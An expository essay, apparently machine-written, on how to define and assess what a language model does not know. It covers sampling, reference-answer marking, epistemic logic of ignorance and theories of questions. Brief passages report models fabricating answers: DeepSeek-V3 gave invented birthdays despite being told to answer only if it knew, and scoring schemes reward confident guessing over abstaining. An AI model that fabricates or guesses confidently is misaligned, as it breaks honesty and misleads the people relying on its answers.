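# What a language model does not know: defining and assessing ignorance in AI answers

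## How a language model answers, and why open questions are hard to mark

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use such models for factual answers, explanations and advice. The same model may give different replies to the same question. To find out what a model does not know, assessors usually compare its reply with one correct reply, called the reference answer (or gold answer), and treat a mismatch as a gap in the model's knowledge. This works adequately for questions with a single correct reply, but many questions have several, and a reply can differ from the reference for reasons other than ignorance.

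### From a question to a reply

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the question and what it has written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary holds three words, with scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software then draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next word. This random draw, called sampling, is the main reason two runs differ. Each run continues from its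 own text, so one early difference can lead to two quite different answers.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so a token i with score z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For the toy example this gives:

| Temperature | "cat" | "ball" | "car" | Chance that two runs draw the same word |
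|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

(The paper puts "cat" at about 0.90 for a temperature of 0.5, but its own scores give 0.86.) *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes two other common settings, which exclude the least probable tokens before the software draws one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to make every run identical. But according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the outputs of models that companies serve online still vary at that setting.

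For short factual answers, uncertainty is concentrated at the start. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution while an open model, Llama-3.1 8B, answered trivia questions. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. It peaked at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply after it. The first token's entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer.

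The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text so that it predicts each next token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this stage alone produces false statements, even when the training text contains none. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which the text repeats many times.

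The second stage, post-training, shapes the model into an assistant and affects whether it answers or declines. Most tests give one point for a correct reply and nothing for a wrong reply or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined. Developers can also reward models for saying "I don't know". In the experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward of this kind cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

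A model's tendency to answer or decline can be measured before it writes anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know". Across ten open models, the sign of this difference (positive for answering, negative for declining) matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. When a question had no answer, or none in the text supplied, the difference was still positive 27% of the time. The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), so these percentages may not hold for the largest systems.

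### Three questions and one way of marking

Three questions will serve as examples throughout.

- "What is the capital of Australia?" is a closed question: it has one correct reply, Canberra.
- "Name a drug that lowers blood pressure" is semi-open: amlodipine, lisinopril, losartan and many others are correct, and a pharmacologist could in principle list them all.
- "Why did the Western Roman Empire fall?" is open: historians give many good answers, and no single correct reply fixes which ones are good.

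Two criteria from *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) explain the difference. The first is whether a question states everything needed to fix its answers, and the second is whether the set of valid answers is finite. The capital question is fully specified and has one answer. The drug question is also specified well enough, and its list of answers is long but finite. The Rome question meets neither criterion, much like the paper's own example, "Why do people lie?". It does not specify what kind of cause the asker has in mind, or whether "fall" means the deposition of the last western emperor in 476 or the loss of territory and revenue over the century before. The list of possible explanations also has no natural end.

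Marking against a reference works well for the capital question. The reference is "Canberra", and a marker who ignores differences in wording, such as "It's Canberra", can accept every correct reply and reject every incorrect one.

If the reference answer to the drug question is "lisinopril" and the model replies "amlodipine", the marker rejects a correct reply. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, discuss the same problem with the request "Name three cities in Europe", where two correct replies may share no city. They sort replies into eight classes: exact, equivalent in meaning, correct but different from the reference, correct with true additions, partial, correct with false additions, invalid, and contradictory. They rank the first three as equally good. Scores that count shared words barely match this ranking. BLEU, a standard word-overlap score,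 put the better of two replies higher 51.6% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Their own score reached 77.7%. It turns the reply and the reference into full statements and uses a classifier to estimate whether each follows from the other. This is an improvement, but the score still depends on a single reference, which is a problem for the drug question. "Amlodipine lowers blood pressure" neither follows from "Lisinopril lowers blood pressure" nor contradicts it. A neutral pair gets 0.30 in each direction, so a good reply would score only 0.30 out of 1 if the classifier were certain the pair was neutral. A full list of acceptable drugs would fix this.

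A list of accepted answers doesn't make it easy to mark a question like why Rome fell. Suppose the reference names barbarian invasions and military overstretch, while the reply focuses on civil wars and the tax revenue lost when the Vandals took North Africa. The reply may be excellent history but barely overlap with the reference. Another reply might copy the reference's phrases and add that the Visigoths deposed the last emperor in 410, which is false, and a score based on shared words would still reward it. Adding more references helps only a little, because good replies differ in which causes they combine, how they weigh them and how much detail they give.

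Repeating an open question is a misleading way to test what a model knows. A model that gives three different explanations of Rome's fall in three runs has not necessarily contradicted itself, and one that gives the same explanation every time may be able to give others. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave only Euclid's proof, though mathematicians have published about 200.

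### Ignorance and four things near it

A marker who concludes that a model is ignorant because its answer doesn't match the reference fails to distinguish between ignorance, error, uncertainty, fabrication and abstention. For now, ignorance can mean lacking the answer to a question, though there are several ways to define "lacking" for a language model.

An error is a reply that is false or does not answer the question. Sampling alone can produce one, even when the model is not ignorant. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and "Sydney" 0.03, it will name Sydney in about three runs out of a hundred, but it would be odd to call it ignorant of the capital.

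Harder cases arise when a model has encoded a fact but cannot recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models tested, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. A model may be able to state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had already distinguished between wrong answers from a model that lacks the fact and those from a model that has it.

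Sok and colleagues found that supplying only the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers, depending on the model. They concede that the token gives away part of the answer, so the fix alone does not prove that the model had the fact. Whether a model is ignorant of a fact that it can complete but not recall depends on the definition of ignorance. Under Calderon and colleagues' criterion, the model does not know the fact.

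Uncertainty describes how a model's probability is spread across possible replies. On the drug question, a model may divide its probability almost evenly between amlodipine, lisinopril and losartan. The spread is wide, but the model is not ignorant, since all three replies are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to an ambiguous question, but a raw token distribution mixes the two. Confidence does not prove knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It replied "2" or "3" every time, but the word has one. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies false replies by knowledge and certainty separately.

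A language model fabricates when it produces specific content that nothing it has learned supports. Many writers call this "hallucination", though that word often covers any fluent falsehood. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses a narrower word, "confabulation", for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them and that tend to change from run to run. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model can also be ignorant without fabricating. If it has learned a false date from a hundred web pages, it will repeat that date consistently rather than make one up.

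Abstention is a reply that declines to answer. A model that responds to the blood-pressure question with advice to see a doctor has abstained, even though it may well be able to name twenty suitable drugs. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish safety refusals from abstention for lack of knowledge. They also count false abstentions, where a model leans towards declining a question that has an answer.

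*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes checks of correctness for treating a model that was wrong with high confidence the same as one that was wrong but expressed suitable doubt.

### Two logics

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and ignorance, and is the usual tool for modelling situations that involve ignorance, according to *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and links each world to the worlds an agent cannot rule out. An agent knows a statement if it holds in all the linked worlds. If Canberra is the capital in some of them and Sydney in others, the agent does not know which city is the capital. Most work in the field deals with knowing that something is so, or whether it is so; *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), for example, presents a logic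 of ignorance "whether". Jaakko Hintikka gave the last chapter of his 1962 book to "knowing who", but that line of work drew much less attention, according to *Beyond knowing that* (2016).

Erotetic logic studies questions and their relation to answers. Its basic notion is the direct answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, quoting Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, describes as a statement that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A direct answer may be false, as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is. Questions also have presuppositions, statements that must be true if the question is to have any true answer. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that there was exactly one. A reply that denies the presupposition corrects the question, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. Theorists distinguish whether-questions,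 which offer a short list of alternatives, from which-questions, which may have infinitely many answers, and from why-questions, which call for explanations. Richard Whately noticed in the nineteenth century that "why?" may be a request for a reason, a cause or a purpose, and the Rome question has the same ambiguity.

An assessor needs both logics, the logic of questions to identify which statements would settle a question and epistemic logic to judge whether the model knows one of them. Suppose someone asks for the name of any drug that lowers blood pressure, and the model can name amlodipine but has no information about lisinopril. By epistemic logic, the model is ignorant of the statement "Lisinopril lowers blood pressure", but it can still answer the question. Lennart Åqvist joined the two subjects in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that to ask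 a question is to command the hearer to bring it about that the asker knows the answer. An assessor, however, asks exam questions, which require the hearer to display knowledge that the examiner may already have.

### The order of the task

To reach a defensible verdict, an assessor first chooses a definition of ignorance, because the model that completes the sentence about Oasis but fails the reversed question will pass under one definition and fail under another. The assessor then decides what would count as an answer to the question, and whether one good instance is enough or the asker wants the full list. Before seeing any replies, the assessor states a test, including how often the model must succeed. The assessor then samples many replies and groups them by meaning, so that "It's Canberra" and "Canberra" count as one answer. Further questions check whether a correct reply was a lucky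 guess and whether a wrong one was a slip. The assessor interprets replies of "I don't know" separately, since training and marking rules affect how often a model gives them. The final verdict covers the question, definition and conditions that the assessor fixed at the start.

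## Choosing what "ignorant" is to mean

Philosophers disagree about what a person must lack to count as ignorant. An assessor has to choose a definition before testing a model, because the same reply can show ignorance under one definition but not under another.

### Three accounts of ignorance

On the standard view, to be ignorant is to lack knowledge. On the new view, it is to lack a true belief. On the normative view, it is to lack knowledge in a way that is also epistemically bad, which means, roughly, that the gap is a defect in the person as someone who tries to find things out. Each account applies both to stated facts and to questions:

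| Account | Ignorant of a fact p | Ignorant of the answer to a question Q |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | p is true, and the agent does not know p | Q has a true direct answer, and the agent does not know the answer |
| New view | p is true, and the agent does not believe p | Q has a true direct answer, and the agent believes no true direct answer |
| Normative view | p is true, the agent does not know p, and this is epistemically bad | Q has a true direct answer, the agent does not know the answer, and this is epistemically bad |

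The accounts differ when someone holds a true belief by luck. Suppose Maria asks a stranger for the capital of Australia. The stranger has no idea, tosses a coin to choose between Canberra and Sydney, and confidently tells her it is Canberra, which she believes. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the capital, since if the coin had landed the other way she would have believed just as firmly that it was Sydney. She is therefore ignorant of the capital on the standard view, but not on the new view, because her belief is true.

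On the normative view, whether Maria is ignorant depends on how she inquired. *Ignorance and Inquiry* defends a version in which ignorance involves both the absence of something like knowledge and an intellectual failing in inquiry. Maria could easily have looked at a map, so she probably counts as ignorant. If she had instead consulted a respected atlas that was right only because two printing errors cancelled out, she would still lack knowledge, but it would be hard to fault her inquiry.

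The new view explains why it would be odd for Maria to keep wondering what the capital is, since she already believes an answer. The normative view fits the fact that few people would call a gardener ignorant for not knowing how many blades of grass are in the lawn. But Willard-Kyle, commenting on Rik Peels's book *Ignorance: A Philosophical Study*, argues that one can be ignorant of insignificant truths, in which case the gardener would be ignorant, but harmlessly.

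Language models often produce answers that are right by luck. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts. If we count the model as believing its own reply (whether models can believe or know anything is a separate problem), then under the new view it is not ignorant when the guess is right. Under the standard view it is still ignorant, which is the result most assessors would want, because a model that guessed correctly once can't be relied on for the next birthday. The normative view is better suited to deciding which gaps a developer should fix, since a model that cannot give a private person's birthday has no obvious defect.

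### Why not knowing is weaker than being ignorant

Under every definition in the table, an agent can be ignorant only of something true. Philosophers call this requirement factivity. Nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't, but that does not make everybody ignorant. Not knowing something is necessary for being ignorant of it, but not sufficient, because it must also be true.

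Some writers define the standard view without the truth condition. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* presents it as simply not knowing, and points out that someone who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 would then be ignorant that 1 + 1 = 3, because they do not know it. The table includes the truth condition because it removes this problem.

The same restriction applies to questions. Neither a person nor a model can know the answer to "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Melbourne?", because both direct answers are false. The question is unsound, so failing to answer it doesn't show ignorance. A test that counts failures on such questions as gaps in knowledge will overstate a model's ignorance.

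Factivity also bears on whether ignorance needs a theory of its own. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance*, raises the worry that studying ignorance might be futile, since we may be able to infer everything about it from what we know about knowledge. If ignorance were just the absence of knowledge, this worry would be hard to answer. But if we can be ignorant only of truths, ignorance is not the exact complement of knowledge, and a theory has to explain which failures to know are cases of ignorance.

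### The definitions in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic makes these distinctions exact. It writes "the agent knows that p" as Kp, and uses ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Logicians call the worlds that an agent cannot rule out accessible, so Kp is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it. Two kinds of ignorance follow:

- The agent is ignorant whether p if it knows neither p nor its negation: Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.
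- The agent is ignorant of the fact that p if p is true and the agent does not know it: p ∧ ¬Kp.

Let p be "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The capital is Canberra in world C, which is the actual world, and Sydney in world S. Whichever world the agent is in, it cannot rule out either one. At C, p is true at one accessible world and false at the other, so the agent is ignorant whether p. Since p is true at C, the agent is also ignorant of the fact that p. At S, the agent would still be ignorant whether p, but since p is false there, it would be ignorant of the fact that Canberra is not the capital.

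Now suppose that from C the agent can access only S, because it is convinced that the capital is Sydney. It is still ignorant of the fact that p, but it is no longer ignorant whether p, because p is false at every accessible world and so K¬p is true. K can't mean "knows" here, since nobody knows a falsehood; it has to mean something like "is convinced". Logicians restore the meaning "knows" by requiring every world to be accessible from itself, a condition called reflexivity. In a reflexive model, anyone who is ignorant of the fact that p is also ignorant whether p.

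A model that replies "Sydney" in every run shows no sign of being undecided, so it would pass a test for indecision alone but fail a test for ignorance of the fact.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* calls this condition disbelieving ignorance and gives it an operator that holds when p is true at the actual world and false at every other accessible world. The definition doesn't depend on whether the actual world is itself accessible, so the undecided agent in the original example also meets it, because S is the only other world that agent can access. The operator matches disbelief only if the agent has excluded the actual world.

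### Ignorance about one's own ignorance

In 2002 the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld spoke of "unknown unknowns", things we don't know we don't know. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, studied when an agent can know about such gaps. The definitions build on ignorance whether:

- The agent has second-order ignorance if it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p, written IIp.
- The agent has Rumsfeld ignorance if it is ignorant whether p and does not know that it is: Ip ∧ ¬KIp.

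The Canberra example contains neither second-order nor Rumsfeld ignorance, because the agent is ignorant at both worlds and therefore knows that it is ignorant. Now suppose the agent can rule out C when it is in S. In S, it would then know that the capital is Sydney. In C, it still cannot rule out either world, so it is ignorant whether p. But for all it can tell, it is in S, where it would not be ignorant. At C, the agent therefore has both second-order and Rumsfeld ignorance.

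Fine worked in a system called S4, whose models are reflexive and transitive. Transitivity means that if one world is accessible from a second, and the second from a third, then the first is accessible from the third. It guarantees that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, a property called positive introspection. Fan (2024), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, sets out Fine's main results and checks which of them hold in a more general framework that uses two accessibility relations. The table gives conditions that are enough for each result:

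| Result | Conditions with one relation | With Fan's two relations, both reflexive and transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order ignorance implies ignorance whether | Transitivity | Holds |
| Second-order ignorance implies Rumsfeld ignorance | Transitivity | Holds |
| Rumsfeld ignorance implies second-order ignorance | Reflexivity | Fails |
| No agent knows that it has Rumsfeld ignorance | Reflexivity | Holds |
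| No agent knows that it has second-order ignorance | Reflexivity and transitivity | Holds |

An agent cannot know of its own Rumsfeld ignorance. If it knew "I am ignorant whether p, and I do not know that I am," it would know the first half. But what it knows must be true, so the second half would be true as well, and it would not know the first half, which is a contradiction.

An agent cannot know that it has second-order ignorance. This result is more surprising, because it seems that an agent could go through everything it knows, find nothing that settles whether it is ignorant whether p, and conclude that it has second-order ignorance. But suppose that it did know this. Then it would have second-order ignorance at every accessible world, including the actual one. Second-order ignorance at the actual world requires an accessible world where the agent is not ignorant whether p. But the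 agent has second-order ignorance at that world too, so by the first result in the table it is ignorant whether p there, which is a contradiction. Fine also showed that in S4, ignorance of the third order and above is equivalent to second-order ignorance.

If these conditions held for a language model, a statement such as "I don't know whether I know that" could never express knowledge of second-order ignorance. An assessor would have to establish that ignorance from outside.

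Fan's reason for using two relations is that a single relation makes Rumsfeld ignorance redundant. It can be written using ignorance whether alone, in any model, as

Ip ∧ (IIp ∨ I(p → Ip)),

where ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then". Rumsfeld ignorance requires at least one accessible world where the agent is not ignorant whether p. If it is ignorant at some accessible worlds and not at others, IIp is true. If it is ignorant at none of them, "if p, then I am ignorant whether p" is false wherever p is true and true wherever p is false, so the agent is ignorant whether that conditional holds. Fan credits this result to Yanjing Wang.

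Fan's framework uses one accessibility relation for knowing whether and a second for knowing that. Every world accessible by the first must also be accessible by the second, which may reach more worlds. Fan gives a counterexample to the result that fails in this framework. The agent is ignorant whether p at every world accessible by the first relation, so it has no second-order ignorance. The second relation reaches one more world, where the agent is not ignorant, so it doesn't know that it is ignorant. A language model might fit this pattern if its answers and its statements about itself drew on different information.

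Fan also gives axioms and rules for deriving exactly the formulas that hold in every model of this kind. An additional axiom covers the reflexive models. Both systems need infinitely many rules, and Fan leaves a finite version and the system for S4 to future work.

### Knowing too much, and never having thought of it

In possible-worlds models, agents know far too much. If q is true in every world where p is true, an agent who knows p also knows q. Someone who has learned the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win, since the rules determine the answer. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. For the same reason, an agent can't know one statement while being ignorant of a logically equivalent one.

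*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* illustrates the problem with a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III, who died in 1702, was not ignorant of whether England could avoid a war with France. The paper then adds a clause to the statement that England can avoid such a war: "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France". The clause is true in every world, so the longer statement is equivalent to the original. In a standard model, William is therefore not ignorant of the longer statement either, even though he had no concept of a nuclear war.

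The paper solves this by giving every statement a topic as well as a set of worlds. The topic of a compound statement combines the topics of its parts, and each agent grasps certain topics. An agent is ignorant whether p if it does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true at some accessible worlds and false at others. William does not grasp the topic of nuclear war, so he is ignorant of the longer statement but not of the shorter one.

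This solves only part of the problem, because a chess player who grasps the topic of chess still knows, in the revised models, everything about it that follows from the rules. The revision also creates a problem for ignorance of a fact. An agent that does not grasp a topic counts as ignorant of every statement about it, including false ones, so factivity holds only for topics the agent grasps. The paper's definition of disbelieving ignorance instead requires the agent to grasp the statement, since it could not otherwise reject it.

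An agent may also grasp a topic but never have considered a particular statement about it. Kubyshkina and colleagues developed a logic for such cases in their work on when ignorance excuses wrongdoing. They start from Peels's four types of ignorance. In disbelieving ignorance the person rejects the truth, in suspending ignorance they suspend judgement, and in deep ignorance they have no attitude towards it. Warrantless ignorance is true belief without knowledge, as in Maria's case. Peels argues that only disbelieving and deep ignorance can fully excuse wrongdoing. A father who gives his daughter chocolate that a stranger has secretly poisoned is blameless if the possibility never crossed his mind. If he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate nearby, and notices that the bar is open, he is partly to blame.

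The usual definitions cannot represent deep ignorance, in which the agent is not considering p at all. Ignorance whether p and ignorance of the fact that p both require an accessible world where p is false, so in effect the agent must be considering that p might be false. Kubyshkina and colleagues add a third truth value, "neither true nor false", for statements that the agent is not considering. For example, someone who has never heard of the novel *Midnight's Children* may wonder whether Kashmir is in India. The statement "Salman Rushdie wrote *Midnight's Children*" then has the third value at the worlds this person considers. In their logic, an agent is excusably ignorant of p if p is true at the actual world but is false or has the third value at every other accessible world.

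Deep ignorance is difficult to test for because asking about a statement brings it to the agent's attention. An open question can avoid this problem. For example, a model might be asked why the Western Roman Empire fell and not mention the loss of North African tax revenue. That explanation may have played no part in producing the answer, even if the model would agree with it when asked directly, or the answer may just have been too short to include it.

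### Assumptions that are doubtful for a language model

The most basic assumption in these models is closure, that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. For language models, closure fails even in the simplest case, where two sentences state the same fact. For example, the language model that can say where Oasis first played fails the reversed question. No possible-worlds model can represent it as knowing the fact in one wording but not the other, since both wordings are true at the same worlds. Adding topics to the model does not help, because both wordings are about the same band and the same club. People have similar trouble when they recognize a name they could not recall. Even so, an assessor who knows that a language model answered one question correctly can't infer that it would also answer the reverse question correctly.

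The assumption that models can introspect is also doubtful. Fine's results need only positive introspection, but many epistemic logics also assume negative introspection, meaning that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. This rules out Rumsfeld ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai when told to answer only if it knew, which is evidence against negative introspection. Positive introspection is doubtful too, because rewarding a model for "I don't know" does not ensure that it declines only when it lacks the answer. Without positive introspection, there is no proof that a model could not know about its own second-order ignorance. The argument about Rumsfeld ignorance still holds, but it assumes that an agent who knows two things together knows each of them separately.

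Finally, the logic assumes that the agent has one stable information state, a single set of worlds that it cannot rule out. A language model has probabilities over replies, and they change with the wording of the question and with whatever the model has written so far. Which worlds these probabilities leave open is unclear. If every reply with a nonzero probability counts as an open possibility, the model knows almost nothing, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. A threshold seems more sensible. Suppose the model counts as knowing an answer if it gives that answer with a probability of at least 0.95. It would then know each of a hundred facts that it states correctly with a probability of 0.97. But if the draws are independent, it would state all hundred correctly only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same threshold it would not know their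 conjunction, so closure fails again.

The definitions of ignorance are still usable because an assessor can apply them to one question at a time. The theorems are less safe to rely on because each depends on assumptions that the assessor would first have to check for the model being assessed.

### Whether question ignorance reduces to ignorance of facts

The logic above concerns statements, but assessors ask questions. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, calls the inability to answer meaningful questions the clearest sign of ignorance. Philosophers disagree about whether not knowing the answer to a question is a separate kind of ignorance or only ignorance of the facts that would answer it.

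Nikolaj Nottelmann and Peels hold that ignorance of a question is only ignorance of facts. On Nottelmann's definition, someone is completely ignorant of a question if it has at least one correct answer and they know none, and partially ignorant if they know no complete answer. Abath (2024) gives the example of his four cats in *Erotetic Ignorance Does Not Reduce to Factive Ignorance*. His friend Ines knows that one of them is called Belchior but not that the others are Sancha, Lupe and Jiji, so she is partially ignorant of what his cats are called. In such cases the missing facts are easy to list. Nottelmann claims that for every instance of question ignorance, there is a set of facts such that being ignorant of them is necessary and sufficient for it.

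The distinction between complete and partial ignorance leaves out the progress someone makes by ruling out wrong answers. Rescher describes a crossword solver who needs a five-letter word for a visitor, beginning with G. The solver does not know the word and so counts as completely ignorant, but has ruled out nearly every word in the language. A possible-worlds model can represent this progress, since the solver has fewer worlds left open than someone who has not read the clue.

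Rescher and Torsten Wilholt object to the reduction because people can identify the questions they can't answer but not the truths they don't know. Someone can sensibly say "I don't know who won the women's marathon at the 2024 Olympics", but not "Sifan Hassan won it, and I don't know that she did", because saying that she won claims the knowledge that the rest of the sentence denies. Peels replies that being ignorant of a fact is different from being able to say so. This seems right. The objection explains why people express their ignorance with questions, and why researchers list open questions rather than unknown truths, but it doesn't show that someone who can't name the winner lacks anything other than a fact.

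Abath's own argument concerns what askers want. He adapts two examples from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg. In the first, Sally, a linguist lecturing abroad, asks who has been attending her talks, and an organizer gives her a complete list of names. She wanted to know what kind of specialists had come, but the names mean nothing to her. She has all the facts that seem to answer her question, but Abath thinks that in one sense she still does not know who attended. In the second example, Sally's flight is landing in Rio de Janeiro when a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. Her answer, "I'm in Rio", shows that she does. When a taxi driver later asks her the same thing on a dark street in the city centre, the same answer shows that she does not.

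Abath concludes that knowing the answer to a question means knowing facts that resolve it by meeting the asker's goals in that context. The question alone therefore does not determine which facts everyone must know to avoid being ignorant of its answer. A general practitioner may know what a virus is by everyday standards but not by those of a panel of virologists.

David Braun defends the opposite position, that goals do not affect what counts as knowing an answer. In his view, any proposition that gives information about a question's subject answers it, so someone who knows only that Mark Twain was an author knows who Mark Twain was. Telling this to an asker who already knows it is unhelpful, but it still answers the question. Abath doesn't try to refute Braun in full, but finds the consequences hard to accept. For example, knowing that someone is a person more than three inches tall would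 be enough to know who they are. An assessor has a further reason to reject Braun's position, because almost any true remark about a subject would count as an answer and hardly any model would count as ignorant.

The Sally cases are less damaging to Nottelmann, however. He claims that each *instance* of question ignorance has its own set of missing facts, and both of Sally's failures fit this. In the taxi she is ignorant of the fact that she is in a particular street, and after the talks she is ignorant of the fact that several phoneticians came. A defender of the reduction can say that the flight attendant and the taxi driver used the same words to ask two different questions, "Which city are you in?" and "Which part of the city are you in?", and that the question asked determines which facts are missing. Abath treats it as one question with different goals. The cases show that the words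 of a question do not determine which facts an agent must know, which both sides can accept.

Whichever side is right, an assessor has to specify the asker's goal before calling a model ignorant. Suppose lisinopril is the only drug for high blood pressure that a model can name. The model is not ignorant if the asker wants an example for a quiz, but if the asker is a doctor choosing a drug for a pregnant patient, "lisinopril" is a useless and even dangerous answer, because drugs of its type can harm the fetus. The model has the same information in both cases, but in the doctor's case it does not know an answer that resolves the question.

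## Working out what would count as an answer

Once an assessor has established the asker's goal, they have to work out which statements would settle the question. Philosophers and linguists have developed several theories of questions that help with this.

### Questions as sets of answers

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that the meaning of a question is the set of propositions that count as answers to it. "Is Canberra or Sydney the capital of Australia?" has two such propositions, while "What is the capital of Australia?" has one for every place that might be the capital.

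Hamblin gave no general criterion for what belongs in a question's set of possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" Someone might reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Only the first counts as an answer in Hamblin's theory, but the grounds for excluding the others are unclear. A language model might give any of the four, so an assessor needs a principle for telling them apart.

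Belnap and Steel's notion of a direct answer is a starting point, because other kinds of reply can be defined from it. Whitcomb and Millson (2023), in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, set out the definitions of inferential erotetic logic, a branch of the logic of questions that Andrzej Wiśniewski founded. A partial answer joins some, but not all, of the direct answers with "or". An eliminative answer denies a direct answer. A corrective reply denies a presupposition. Applied to "Is the capital of Australia Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne?", the definitions give:

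| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | "It is Canberra." |
| Partial | "It is Canberra or Sydney." |
| Eliminative | "It isn't Sydney." |
| Corrective | "It is none of those three." |

A model that can only say "It isn't Sydney" does not know the answer, but, like Rescher's crossword solver, it has made some progress. Marking its reply as simply wrong would hide that progress.

Models often reply with a name instead of a full statement. The linguist Manfred Krifka treats a question as a function that turns a short answer into a proposition, paired with a restriction on what the function can apply to. For "Which student called?", the function turns "Mary" into "Mary called", and the restriction admits only students. The restriction is useful for marking replies. If a model is asked for a drug that lowers blood pressure and replies "exercise", the statement "Exercise lowers blood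 pressure" is true, but exercise isn't a drug, so the reply is not an answer.

### Partitions and information states

Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof (1984) began with the exhaustive answer, which gives every instance and implies that there are no others. If Paul and Nina are the only dinner guests, the exhaustive answer to "Who is coming to dinner?" is "Only Paul and Nina are coming". A question has exactly one true exhaustive answer in each possible world, so it divides the worlds by their answers into groups, called cells, that do not overlap and leave no world out. Mathematicians call such a division a partition.

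On this theory, an agent knows the answer to a question if every world in its information state lies in the same cell as the actual world. This standard is demanding because someone who knows what John reads must also know what he doesn't read. If only Bill is walking, someone who believes that Bill and Suzy are both walking does not know who is walking, despite being right about Bill.

It isn't always clear what the exhaustive answer is to a question such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The natural answers are "If Ann comes, Bill will" and "If Ann comes, Bill won't". On logicians' usual reading of "if", both are true in any world where Ann stays at home, so they overlap and cannot be cells of a partition. The reply "Ann isn't coming" makes the question moot without resolving it in the way the asker intended.

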